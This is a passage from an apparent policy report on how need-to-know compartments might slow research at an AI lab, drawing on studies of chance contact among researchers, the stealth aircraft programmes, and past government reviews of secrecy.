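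A 2015 study by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani partly favors secrecy. They ran a contest in which programmers worked on a computational biology problem. Some contestants could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, while others could not see them until the end. Early disclosure improved existing solutions efficiently, but it also made contestants experiment less and try a narrower range of approaches.

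The two results are compatible. A mouse can serve hundreds of different studies, so sharing it leads researchers to work on a wider range of questions. A contest has one problem and one ranking, so seeing the current leader's code tempts everyone to copy it. A lab that doesn't know which of several approaches will work might therefore benefit from keeping a few teams apart for a while. It would gain much less from separating them once one approach had clearly won, or from hiding tools that all of them could use.

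### From separate organizations to separate teams

These studies all measure barriers between organizations, countries or independent competitors. None covers two teams in the same company that were kept from sharing information, so the findings apply to internal compartments only by analogy.

The basic mechanism also applies inside an AI lab. Dr. Chen cannot improve a training recipe she has never heard of, whether its inventors work for another company or on the next floor. The finding about the best research probably applies too, since a lab has the strongest reason to hide the ideas that would help its own staff most.

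The results on firms leaving their fields are much less relevant to an AI lab. A secrecy order kept an inventor from selling the invention, so small firms without a government customer had good reason to try something else. A lab that compartmentalizes an idea can still use it in its products and keep its customers, though its researchers may dislike losing the chance to publish or discuss their work.

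A lab also has managers who can see into several compartments and pass on what another team needs. Most secret patents had no one in that role. The contractors in Gross's study came closest, since they could ask to share their inventions.

Distance is the hardest part of the analogy to judge. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that secrecy orders had little effect on inventors near the owners of the older patents and a much larger effect on those far away. They suggest that people in the same area share a stock of knowledge and can learn from each other without patent documents. Colleagues in one building are closer still, so a lab that keeps its ideas from outsiders may lose little of its own follow-on work. But internal compartments also restrict the everyday conversations through which colleagues learn.

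## What is lost when researchers stop meeting by chance

Szilard could not have asked Urey's group for its uranium tetrafluoride because he did not know the group had any, so a faster process for approving requests would not have helped him. People often learn such things when a colleague happens to mention them.

Economists have studied chance contact through events that brought people together or kept them apart for reasons unrelated to their work. They generally find that chance contact leads to collaborations that would not otherwise have happened. There is less evidence that it speeds up an organization's research overall, and none of these studies tests a need-to-know rule.

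A need-to-know rule could do more harm than a drop in how often researchers meet. Suppose Dr. Chen's training runs keep failing, and 5 of the 100 researchers on other teams know why. Each week she discusses her work with two of those 100, chosen at random. After ten weeks, or 20 conversations, there is a 64% chance that she has talked to someone who knows the cause. If she had only 15 conversations, the chance would still be 54%. But if the rule forbids her to describe the failure outside her team, she could have all 20 conversations and not learn the cause. She could submit a formal request, but she would not know which team to send it to.

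### Desks and lunch tables

Thomas Allen, a management researcher at MIT, spent years recording who talked to whom in research and engineering laboratories. In *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977), he reported that the chance that two engineers would discuss technical matters in a given week fell steeply as the distance between their desks increased to 30 metres. Beyond about 50 metres, extra distance made little difference. Companies tend to seat people who work together near each other, so distance does not explain the whole pattern.

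Allen also compared teams that had worked on the same problem in different organizations, and found that the better teams had consulted more with colleagues elsewhere in their own organization. He found that much of the information from outside the organization arrived through a few people he called gatekeepers, who read widely, knew many outsiders and passed on what they learned.

In *The Idea Factory* (2012), Jon Gertner relates that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the AT&T research laboratory whose staff invented the transistor, wondered what its most prolific inventors had in common. They found that many of these inventors often had breakfast or lunch with Harry Nyquist, an engineer who was good at drawing people out. This well-known anecdote does not show how many unproductive engineers also ate with Nyquist, or whether he preferred the company of productive ones.

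### The Paris laboratories that had to move

The removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris, a large centre for science and medicine, provided a better test. The work began in 1997, and the body in charge of it moved laboratories around the campus for 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard for where the scientists wanted to go, so many ended up beside people they would not have chosen.

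*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used almost 40,000 papers to compare pairs of laboratories before and after these moves. The moves put 383 pairs in the same building and separated 248. Once two laboratories shared a building, they became 3.5 times as likely to publish together. But only 0.4% of all pairs published a joint paper in a given year, and the increase took at least two years to appear.

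The effect seemed to come mainly from laboratories that had worked on different topics and cited different papers, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the overall result. Their scientists were the least likely to have met at a conference or read each other's work. But separating two laboratories did not significantly reduce their chance of publishing together. Catalini concluded that the main obstacle to collaboration was scientists not knowing about each other, and that those who already knew each other could keep working together at a distance.

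If that is right, an AI lab that introduces compartments might notice little harm at first, because its staff already know who works on what. The loss would grow as people left and new employees arrived who had never met anyone outside their team. But a need-to-know rule would also stop staff from telling old colleagues about their work, which the Paris scientists could still do despite the distance between them.

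Proximity also affected quality. Collaborating laboratories that had come to share a building were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, while separated pairs produced fewer such papers.

These results do not show that the campus did more research overall when neighbours mixed. Only 6% of campus papers involved more than one of its laboratories. While laboratories were away from their original buildings, they did a smaller share of their campus work with other laboratories but published more papers than those that had not yet moved or had already returned. This comparison is less reliable than the one between pairs, because laboratories may have been growing or changing in other ways. Still, an AI lab could lose many of its cross-team projects without a visible drop in output, at least for a few years.

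### Ninety minutes at Harvard

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, found that even a short meeting can matter. In early 2012, about 400 researchers from Harvard and its hospitals attended an evening event required of applicants for medical imaging grants. The team randomly assigned them to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes looking at posters of one another's ideas and discussing them.

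Of the pairs who had shared a room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had attended on the same night in different rooms. That is a 75% increase, but only 19 same-room pairs applied together, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 112%, so the true effect could be very small.

Every participant in the experiment also received a booklet with everyone's name, contact details and poster, so a researcher could have found a partner from another room by reading it. Meeting in person still seems to have helped, which suggests that an internal directory of projects would not fully replace conversation in a compartmentalized lab.

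Boudreau and colleagues measured whether researchers formed teams, not the research they went on to do. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had shared a room and pairs who had not. The event also took an evening of each participant's time, and Boudreau and colleagues did not claim that it made science more productive overall.

The increase came almost entirely from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two cancer researchers. In Paris, the increase came mainly from laboratories in less related fields. Perhaps 90 minutes is long enough for two specialists to find a joint project, while people from different fields need years as neighbours. If the most useful chance meetings are between specialists in the same area, a lab can keep most of the benefit by putting them in one compartment. But managers will struggle to predict who should be together if the most useful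 meetings are between people with little in common.

### When the saloons closed

*Bar Talk* (Andrews, 2021) found that the total output of whole counties fell after American states closed their saloons in the years before national Prohibition. Neither of the two studies above found such a fall in an organization when people had less contact. Skilled workers from different firms discussed their trades in saloons, some of which had names such as "Mechanics' Exchange". Many inventors of the time were such workers, including machinists and carpenters.

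When a state banned alcohol, counties that already had no saloons were largely unaffected, while the others lost their main meeting places. Andrews compared patents in the two groups, using only counties with consistent laws on alcohol so that a change in local attitudes would not explain the result. In his 2021 draft, patents fell by 8% to 18% in the counties that lost their saloons, relative to those that had none. His 2023 summary for the Cato Institute, based on a later draft, gives 13% to 35%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Patenting recovered within five or six years as people found other places to meet.

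Several checks suggest that patenting fell because people lost chances to talk. It barely fell among women, who had been largely excluded from saloons. It fell more in counties that had more bartenders per person before prohibition, and less where people could meet in places such as barbershops. It did not fall in states that voted on prohibition and rejected it.

The recovery did not extend to people who had held patents before the ban, who were still patenting less five years later. According to the Cato Institute summary, they kept working with their old partners but struggled to find new ones. In the 2021 draft, they had shifted from old partners to new ones, so this detail is uncertain. Andrews also concluded that social contact helped inventors by exposing them to ideas as well as by introducing them to collaborators. Counts of joint papers or grant applications would miss the first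 benefit.

A researcher in a compartmentalized lab could still talk freely to her own team, which may include most of the people who can help her. But the inventors Andrews studied could rebuild their lost contacts by meeting in a café or a speakeasy, while she would be breaking the lab's rules if she did the same. A lab that enforced those rules well would prevent the recovery Andrews observed.

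### Microsoft at home and start-ups on one floor

Of these studies, *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Teevan and colleagues, 2021) covers the setting closest to a large AI company. It uses records of emails, calendars, messages and calls from 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the switch to remote work in 2020. It compares employees who moved out of the office with those who were already working remotely before the pandemic. Both groups lived through it, so the comparison helps separate the effects of remote work from those of closed schools and general stress.

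Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?* reports that the share of collaboration time employees spent with other groups fell by about a quarter when they worked from home. They also had less real-time communication, such as scheduled meetings. They could still message anyone in the company, so having the tools to reach other groups was not enough to keep them in contact.

Yang and colleagues suggested that the drop of a quarter in contact between groups could make it harder to share new information, but they measured communication, not the quality or quantity of the work. The number of useful ideas need not have fallen by as much, because some of the lost meetings may have been a waste of time.

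Maria Roche, Alexander Oettl and Catalini studied 251 start-ups in a large American co-working building that allocated offices at random, and tracked which web technologies each company adopted. A start-up was more likely to adopt a technology if a close neighbour already used it. Companies more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than companies on different floors. The effect was strongest between companies that socialized with each other but were otherwise dissimilar. Adoption shows that useful knowledge moved between companies, which email records cannot show, though adopting a web tool is a much smaller step than inventing a training method.

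### When separation helps

Too much contact can also harm research if it leads everyone to abandon a good idea at the same time. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007, 2010) studied this with computer models of scientists choosing between methods. Each scientist tries whichever method looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of connected colleagues. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better method.

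Suppose an established training method succeeds half the time, and a new one would succeed 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. Four teams try the new method five times each, and each team drops it if fewer than half of the trials it knows about succeeded.

| | Teams share all their results | Teams see only their own results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given team drops the new method | 13% | 32% |
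| Chance that all four teams drop it | 13% | 1% |

Sharing results helps most teams make the right choice immediately, because 20 trials are more informative than five. But if chance makes the better method look worse in the combined results, every team goes back to the old method and nobody collects the data that would reveal the error. Teams that work separately are each more likely to make a mistake, but at least one almost always continues with the better method. The others benefit only once that team tells them about it.

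David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) found a similar pattern in a model with many possible solutions. Their simulated problem-solvers copied a connected colleague who was doing better, and otherwise tried small changes to their own solution. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but copying soon eliminated most of the alternatives, and poorly connected groups eventually found better solutions. Consistent with this, early disclosure narrowed the range of approaches in Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest. In the Paris moves, too, laboratories were 20% more similar in the papers they cited after five or more years as neighbours, and Catalini found that separated laboratories grew less similar.

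Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) re-examined Zollman's model and found that separation helps only when the problem is hard, for example because there are few researchers or the methods are almost equally good. In a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, people in well-connected groups found better solutions than people in poorly connected ones, even though the type of task should have favoured the poorly connected groups. Frontier AI research may often be hard enough for Zollman's effect to apply, since large training runs are too expensive to repeat many times. Small experiments are cheap to repeat, so sharing their results is less risky.

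These models also provide little support for permanent compartments. Their sparsely connected groups are still connected, so a good method eventually reaches everyone. In a fully siloed lab, the team that found it might be forbidden to explain it. A lab can also keep pursuing several approaches without hiding anything, by paying one team to continue with the new method after others have given up. Zollman found that stubborn scientists could preserve a variety of approaches even in well-connected groups.

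### What a siloed lab could expect

The evidence makes it likely that compartments would reduce useful contact between teams and that a formal request process would replace only part of it, but we can't use it to estimate the slowdown. Catalini's factor of 3.5 measures how often particular laboratories collaborated, and the 75% increase at Harvard measures grant applications, so neither can be converted into a percentage of research speed. The fall in patents after saloons closed does measure output, but among tradesmen a century ago who lost a meeting place that served a whole town.

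All five studies also changed how easily people could meet but left them free to discuss whatever they liked. No study has tested need-to-know rules in an industrial AI lab, where two researchers at adjacent desks might not be allowed to discuss their work. Such rules could do more damage than distance does, or less if managers draw the boundaries well and most useful conversations take place within a team.

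A lab could recover some of the lost contact by letting people from different compartments discuss their problems without revealing their methods. Dr. Chen could then describe her failed training runs at a general meeting, much as scientists raised problems at the Los Alamos colloquium, and someone who recognized the failure could start a formal request on her behalf. This would not work if describing the problem revealed a secret, as it sometimes would in AI research, because a rival can benefit from knowing that an approach does not work.

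Another option is to give a few well-connected researchers access to several compartments, so they can do what Allen's gatekeepers did. They would notice some connections that formal requests miss. But they would also be a foreign intelligence service's top recruitment targets, and RAND's strictest level forbids members of the most sensitive compartments from belonging to another.

A lab could measure part of this loss before it compartmentalizes. It could randomly choose which teams attend shared technical sessions for several months, then count how often they adopt one another's methods or repeat experiments another team has already done. This would miss inventions that take years to appear, as the joint papers in Paris did, but it would directly measure useful work in an AI lab, which none of the existing studies does.

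## Stealth aircraft: one fast secret programme and one that failed

Unlike the people in the studies of chance contact, the engineers who worked on America's stealth aircraft, which are very hard to detect on radar, were not free to discuss their work. Lockheed flew a demonstrator, Have Blue, 20 months after winning the contract, and the fighter based on it, the F-117, entered service in October 1983. The Navy's A-12 stealth attack aircraft never flew. The Pentagon cancelled it in January 1991, after its builders had spent $3.88 billion.

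Both programmes were highly secret, so secrecy alone does not explain why one was fast and the other failed. Lockheed's engineers could get most of what they needed from colleagues in the same building. The A-12's builders claimed they needed secrets held by another military service and received them too late.

### A small team behind a wall

The Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret aircraft division in Burbank, California, won the contract for the Have Blue stealth aircraft in April 1976. Ben Rich, who ran the division, recalls in his memoir *Skunk Works* that about 80 shop workers built the two aircraft. Designers spent at least a third of each day on the shop floor, and two or three shop workers were usually upstairs in the design room. The specialists in weight, structure and flight testing sat about two feet apart. Rich kept a stealth engineer, Alan Brown, on the shop floor to answer the workers'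 questions.

Most of the barriers were between the project and outsiders, as they are at some secretive companies. One of the rules that Kelly Johnson, Rich's predecessor, had written for the division limited the number of people on a project "in an almost vicious manner". Another, in Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules*, called for strict control of outsiders' access to the project and its staff.

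A strike showed how useful the shared knowledge was. Lockheed's mechanics walked out in late August 1977, when the first aircraft still had no fuel system, hydraulics or landing gear. Thirty-five managers and engineers finished it by working 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and it flew on its target date of December 1. The head of flight testing helped assemble the landing gear. People who had seen only their own part of the design would have had much more trouble taking over.

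Have Blue also needed few secrets from other programmes. It used a flight computer from the F-16 fighter, a navigation system from the B-52 bomber and other existing parts. An Air Force major ordered parts in separate batches and used false return addresses and drop boxes to hide where the parts were going.

Secrecy even saved some time. General Larry Welch, who oversaw the project for the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, told Rich that only five people at its headquarters had access. He took decisions to the Pentagon's research chief once a month, and said "the bureaucracy was cut out" because the project was so classified. As in the Manhattan Project, this benefit came from keeping officials out, not from separating the engineers.

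### What security cost Lockheed

Later in 1976 the Air Force classified Have Blue as Top Secret with special access controls, which limit information more tightly than Top Secret classification alone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*, the programme's management also moved from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to an Air Force special projects office to improve security. Johnson urged Rich to get the classification changed or drop the project. He warned that the new rules would "increase your costs twenty-five percent" and make it almost impossible to get work done. Rich said Johnson was "seldom wrong" about such things.

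Johnson therefore forecast the 25% and Rich endorsed it, but neither man measured it. Rich's memoir allows a rough check. Before the new classification, Johnson had estimated that the two aircraft would cost $28 million. Rich gives the final cost as $30 million and the test pilot Bill Park gives it as $34 million, which is 7% to 21% over the estimate. Security was probably not the only cause. The aircraft flew on schedule, so the second part of Johnson's warning was clearly too pessimistic.

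The rules still took up a lot of time. Nobody could be alone in a room with a blueprint, so if one of two machinists went to the toilet, the other had to lock the drawing away until he came back. Rich had to make a separate case for each worker's need to know, and the Air Force gave no reasons when it refused. A full background investigation took about nine months, almost half the time from contract to first flight.

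Rich avoided much of this delay by winning exemptions. The Air Force agreed to require full investigations only for the few technicians who needed to know how visible the aircraft was on radar. It gave 20 specialists temporary clearances and let many veterans of earlier secret projects work without new ones. Have Blue's speed is therefore poor evidence that a lab could apply such rules in full without losing time.

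### The F-117 outgrows its team

Lockheed signed the contract for the first five F-117s on November 1, 1978, and agreed to fly one by July 1980. The first flight took place on June 18, 1981, about 11 months late. Rich still wrote proudly that the F-117 took five years to reach its first operational squadron, while the F-18, a conventional fighter, took ten. But he was comparing his own aircraft with a competitor's, and the Air Force had given him a head start by signing a contract for engineering work on the F-117 in November 1977, a month before Have Blue flew.

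The Skunk Works grew quickly and by 1981 employed 7,500 people across all its projects. Security clearance for a new worker could take more than nine months. Rich put many of those waiting for clearance in remote buildings he called "ice boxes", where they made harmless-looking parts. Most of the new workers did not know they were building a fighter, or whether Lockheed planned to make ten or 50. Staff redrew plans to remove the aircraft's serial numbers, then renumbered the parts when they reached the main assembly line. Rich wrote that he "had to make us inefficient".

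This was internal compartmentalization. It certainly required extra labour, but it probably accounts for only some of the 11 months. Brown recalled that cracks in the tailpipe set the project back by months, and that the airspeed probes took two and a half years to perfect. Lockheed also struggled to find aluminium, machine shops and skilled workers during a boom in aircraft orders.

The ice boxes worked because Lockheed could specify each part in advance, as Groves could with his detonators. The tailpipe and probe engineers could not have done this, because any change they made could affect how the aircraft looked on radar.

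The outer security seems to have held fairly well. The defence secretary publicly confirmed in 1980 that stealth research existed, but the Air Force denied the F-117's existence until 1988, according to *Ben Rich's "Odd-Looking Flying Machine"* (2009). Meanwhile, a toy company sold 700,000 models of a supposed stealth fighter based partly on an older Lockheed spy plane. Congress was furious about the apparent leak, although the model looked nothing like the real aircraft.

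### The A-12's missing knowledge

In 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft that could fly from carriers. The price was fixed at about $4.8 billion. The companies were to deliver the first of eight test aircraft in June 1990 and the rest monthly until January 1991 (Spiers, 2013, *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States*).

The companies delivered no aircraft. By December 1990 they were almost two years behind and spending $120 million to $150 million a month. They told the Navy that finishing would cost unacceptably more than the contract price, and offered to absorb a loss of $1.5 billion if the Navy would pay their remaining costs. The Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991. It declared the companies in default and demanded that they return about $1.35 billion.

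Weight was one of the main problems. The aircraft kept gaining weight beyond what the contract allowed, which is especially serious for an aircraft that has to take off from a ship.

The companies blamed secrecy for much of this. By 1988 the Air Force had had the F-117 in service for more than four years, and Northrop was building its B-2 stealth bomber. The trial judge's opinion, *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. United States* (Hodges, 1996), lists the knowledge that the companies said the government had withheld, including ways of estimating a stealth aircraft's weight, methods for making parts from composite materials, and techniques for engines and electronics. They said that without this knowledge they had solved technical problems through "extensive, often duplicative efforts at great expense". They had expected access to the two Air Force programmes and eventually got it, but they claimed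 it came too late.

American contract law gave them a possible defence, because the government must not withhold vital information that it knows a contractor lacks and has no reason to look for. In Spiers's example, a company agreed to mass-produce a new disinfectant. The government knew from its own research that one ingredient had to be ground but did not tell the company, and a court held the government responsible for the resulting loss.

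The government replied that the companies had already learned the relevant methods on other secret Air Force programmes. In its Supreme Court brief, the Justice Department said it also had other defences to the claim. The department's *Court Rules in Government's Favor On Cancelled Navy Contract* (2007) says the programme was cancelled because it had run into serious technical difficulties and gone far over budget. A federal appeals judge, quoted by Courthouse News, wrote that the companies had trouble with the schedule and the aircraft's weight "from the start".

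Those two explanations are compatible. Companies without the Air Force's methods for estimating weight might well have had trouble with weight from the start, but companies that had the methods and used them badly might have had the same trouble.

Gordon (1995), the president of the Skunk Works, later made a similar complaint about secrecy in general. In *Point Paper Response to Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy*, he told a government commission that classifying too much technology "inhibits information exchange between programs" and leads to "reinventing the wheel". His complaint gives the A-12 claim some support, because his company had built the F-117. But he named no case of repeated research, and he was arguing for rules that would cost his company less.

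### Why the courts could not decide

To decide whether the government had withheld vital knowledge, a court would have had to examine what the government knew about stealth. The government cleared ten members of the companies' legal team to see secret material on the F-117 and B-2, and four of them could see even the most sensitive parts. In March 1993, a former Navy official's testimony revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to know. The transcript circulated as an unclassified document for about a month before security officials noticed. After a second disclosure that July, the Air Force warned that even simple questions were too risky, and Hodges ended the inquiry.

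Hodges thought both sides had enough evidence to make a persuasive case, but so many important facts remained hidden that any ruling on the withheld knowledge would have been a "sham". In 1996 he ruled that the government had terminated the contract for its own convenience, and awarded the companies $1.2 billion. An appeals court reversed him. By 2009, after more trials and appeals, the courts had concluded instead that the companies had defaulted, still without hearing their main defence.

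On May 23, 2011, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that result too. In its opinion, available on FindLaw, the court reasoned that the government could not collect on a claim while secrecy blocked a plausible defence to it. The companies therefore kept the $1.35 billion but did not get the $1.2 billion. The court left open whether the government had been obliged to share its knowledge with them. The parties settled in January 2014, and no court ever decided whether secrecy had delayed the A-12.

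The companies plausibly repeated some work the Air Force had already done. We can't tell how much of the two-year delay this caused, and the companies had billions of dollars at stake in arguing that it caused a lot.

### What differed between the programmes

| | Have Blue | F-117 | A-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | April 1976 | November 1978 | 1988 |
| First flight | December 1977, on target | June 1981, 11 months late | Due in 1990, never happened |
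| Workforce | About 80 shop workers, plus engineers | Larger, with many new workers | Two large companies |
| Secrets needed from other programmes | Few | Mainly Have Blue's, from the same division | The F-117's and B-2's, according to the companies |
| Who controlled those secrets | Lockheed's managers, within Air Force rules | Lockheed's managers, within Air Force rules | The Air Force, although the Navy was the customer |

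Team size mattered. Have Blue was small enough for its specialists to sit together, while the A-12 cost more each month than Have Blue did in total, even after adjusting for inflation. But the F-117 programme also outgrew its original team and still succeeded.

The F-117's designers had built Have Blue themselves, so they already had the most important knowledge they needed, whereas the A-12's builders had to ask for it. Hodges explains that the agency in charge of a special access programme decides who may see it and grants access sparingly. The Navy wanted the A-12 to succeed but could not grant access to the Air Force's files. The Air Force would have been blamed for a leak and would have gained little from a better Navy aircraft.

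The contracts do not fully explain the difference either. Lockheed also had to build its first five F-117s for a fixed price of $350 million and guarantee that they would be as hard to detect as a wooden model. But it had decades of experience with secret aircraft, and the F-117 did not have to operate from a carrier. With so few programmes, we can't separate these advantages from the effect of access.

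### A lab with thousands of staff

An AI lab with thousands of staff and a shared codebase is much larger than the Have Blue team, and its teams need each other's results, much as the A-12's builders said they needed the Air Force's. Dr. Chen cannot choose training data well without knowing something about another team's recipe. If that team's head alone decides what she may see, he is in the Air Force's position, because he would be blamed for a leak but get little credit for her success.

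A lab has one advantage over the Navy because both teams work for the same company. It could let someone responsible for both teams' results decide whether to share information, and that person would bear the consequences of refusing as well as the risk of sharing. The lab should also settle access before a project starts. The A-12's builders had agreed to a price and a schedule while they were still waiting for access.

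A lab could also copy Have Blue by giving a promising idea to a small team that keeps its work secret from the rest of the lab. The team could use the lab's common code, as Rich's engineers used the F-16's computer, while keeping its new work out of the shared repository. This would slow research only a little while the idea needed a few people, but it would slow it more once the lab wanted to use the idea in its main model, because many more people would have to work with it. Lockheed handled that stage by giving newcomers parts they could make without knowing what the parts were for. A lab could do the same with some routine engineering, but a researcher usually has to understand a training method to improve it.

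## Official reviews of secrecy and the Los Alamos shutdown of 2004

The A-12's builders complained that secrecy had made them repeat other people's work. Two groups of senior scientists had earlier weighed such losses against the value of keeping secrets. One concluded in 1970 that the Pentagon could benefit from cutting its technical secrets by as much as 90%. The other concluded in 1982 that America would usually gain more security from faster research than from tighter secrecy.

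Neither group measured how much secrecy slows research. A later shutdown at the Los Alamos laboratory gives a rough measure of a related loss, the work missed when security and safety incidents halt a laboratory. In July 2004 Los Alamos stopped nearly all its work after staff reported two secret disks missing and a laser injured a student. Investigators found that the disks had never existed, and the laboratory probably lost about 8% of a year's work.

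### A guess of one to five years

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), an expert body that advises the Pentagon, wrote the 1970 review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* calls its members "stellar". Seitz, the chairman, had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Alexander Flax had run the agency responsible for America's spy satellites, and William McLean had led the development of the Sidewinder missile. Another member was Edward Teller, by then famous for his work on the hydrogen bomb. They had all worked with military secrets, so officials could not easily dismiss them as outsiders.

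The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised the Pentagon not to count on keeping anything vital secret for more than one year, because rivals could steal an idea or discover it themselves. It gave a few examples as evidence. Soviet spies had quickly learned about the wartime atomic bomb, and Britain and China had built hydrogen bombs without long delays, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy.

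If a secret lasts only a year or two, keeping it delays a rival by at most that long, while the secrecy rules slow the country's own researchers for as long as they stay in force. The task force thought officials had paid too little attention to the slowdown at home. It wanted them to weigh that slowdown against the delay to rivals whenever they classified something, and to set an end date for the secrecy, usually within one to five years.

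Some secrets probably lasted longer than the task force expected. The Air Force denied the F-117's existence for about ten years after signing the contract for it, although Soviet intelligence may have known about the plane despite the denials. A one-year lead also matters more in some fields than in others. A fighter might take a decade to develop, so a year was a small part of that time. RAND's researchers cited an estimate that better algorithms have halved the computing power language models need every eight months. If that rate continues, a one-year lead in algorithms would cut the computing power needed by a factor of nearly three.

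The task force also criticized special access rules, the Pentagon's closest equivalent to compartments. It thought they were "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs" because they shut out competent people who might have contributed ideas. It made an exception for the Second World War, when most of the best scientists already worked full-time on secret research.

The task force examined only one special access programme, Eighth Card, and decided that the rules should never have applied to it. A single case gives little support for a general warning. Have Blue flew on schedule seven years later under similar rules, though it needed few people and few secrets from other programmes.

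The task force wanted the Pentagon to protect detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques rather than hide research. Research benefits from many people's ideas, while a finished design mostly needs people to build it. An AI lab would find it harder to separate the two. Its researchers can put a new training method into a product quickly, so the same few pages of notes may be both early research and close to a blueprint.

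### Security by accomplishment

By 1982 the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, and some officials wanted tighter controls on what scientists could publish or discuss with foreigners. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after its chairman, Dale Corson, advised against most such controls on universities. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning the country should stay ahead by doing research faster.

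The panel had access to secret intelligence and still reported a strong consensus that universities and open science accounted for very little of what the Soviets acquired. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, and little time passed between basic science and practical use.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
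- Acquiring it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States was the only source, or any other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even when a project met all four criteria, the panel often preferred restrictions milder than classification. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from the project, or take 60 days to suggest changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel thought officials should consider classification if research would demonstrably lead to military products within a short time.

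Frontier AI research would clearly meet the first condition and often the second. Whether it met the fourth would depend on the idea, since a lab gains nothing by hiding a method from a rival that has already found it. The panel's general preference for openness therefore doesn't show what it would have recommended for AI.

The panel was also considering a different choice from the one AI labs face. A university scientist who publishes a paper informs colleagues and rivals at the same time, so controls on publication slow both. An AI lab can stop publishing and still let its own staff talk to each other. The argument for accomplishment over secrecy is therefore stronger against internal compartments than against security around the lab as a whole.

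*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for people who classify information at the Department of Energy, describes how need-to-know rules inside laboratories can stop a scientist from discussing a problem with a well-informed colleague in another group, even if both hold the same clearance. In secret fields, information moves mostly through written reports instead. The chapter also cites an estimate that information security can account for up to half the total cost of a secret development project. At that limit, security would double the cost, whereas Kelly Johnson predicted a 25% increase for Have Blue. According to the chapter, however, nobody has measured these indirect costs well, and officials must weigh them against the delay secrecy causes an adversary.

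### Teller's comparison

Teller later argued for openness in *The Secrecy Charade*, a 1982 article in Reason. He wrote that the Soviet Union was probably ahead in military areas, so American secrecy there was useless. America was ahead in high-technology industries, and he thought trying to hide its progress there slowed it down. He proposed declassifying nearly everything after one year and requiring a presidential order for each exception.

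The two groups of fields differed in much more than secrecy. A computer company had many customers and competitors, while a weapons programme usually had one buyer. The two countries also used their scientists differently. In *Kicking the Secrecy Habit* (1973), Teller himself wrote that Soviet scientists were less reluctant than Americans to do military research.

The Soviet Union is also an awkward example for his case because, by his own account, it was far more committed to secrecy than the United States. If secrecy were the main reason for slow progress, the Soviets should have been behind in military technology, not ahead.

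The Soviets may not have been ahead. Physics Today's *Edward Teller in the Public Arena* presents the Soviet lead as Teller's own judgement, which was also a reason for his opposition to arms control. Stealth was one of the most secret American fields, and Lockheed had already flown the F-117.

A better test would follow one field before and after the government opened it. The Defense Science Board's task force noted that America's lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government decided in 1946 to release wartime research, and that work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. Both examples support Teller, but companies were turning to civilian markets after the war and the government was promoting nuclear power in the 1950s, so both fields would probably have grown anyway.

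Teller's 1973 article offers a closer comparison, between the two main ways scientists were trying to control nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. In 1958 the United States opened its research on confining hot gas with magnetic fields, but it kept much of its later work on laser fusion secret. By 1973, Teller thought the most promising design for a fusion reactor was the tokamak, a magnetic device that Soviet scientists had invented and discussed openly. The two approaches relied on different physics, however, and laser fusion was much newer.

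American scientists learned of the tokamak because the Soviets had opened their research too. A lab that published while its rivals did not might receive nothing in return. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* quotes Seitz and Eugene Wigner, who warned after a conference with Soviet scientists in 1955 that America would find it very hard to stay ahead if the other side learned everything America knew and revealed nothing.

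Teller wanted to keep some things secret. He thought a secret that could be told in a few sentences would not last long, whereas companies had protected complicated know-how for long periods. An AI lab that agreed would put more effort into guarding its training code and detailed settings than into hiding a simple idea from its own researchers.

### New rules after the Wen Ho Lee affair

In 1999, Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of passing nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never proved that he had spied, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. Meanwhile, the president's intelligence advisers reviewed security across the Department of Energy. They called their report *Science At Its Best; Security At Its Worst*, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

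Congress and the department responded with polygraph tests for people in sensitive weapons programmes and tighter limits on visitors from countries such as China and Russia. A commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, reported in 2002 that the department's security policies risked damaging both its security and its science. The commission was judging risk, as the 1970 and 1982 reviews had, and did not measure how much research was lost.

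Teller opposed the proposals to add security and exclude foreigners. He wrote for the Hoover Institution that Klaus Fuchs had sped up Soviet research by "maybe" three years or "maybe" 20, but he argued that President Truman had responded correctly by accelerating American weapons research instead of adding security measures. He also pointed out that people from abroad, such as Enrico Fermi, had been essential to past military successes.

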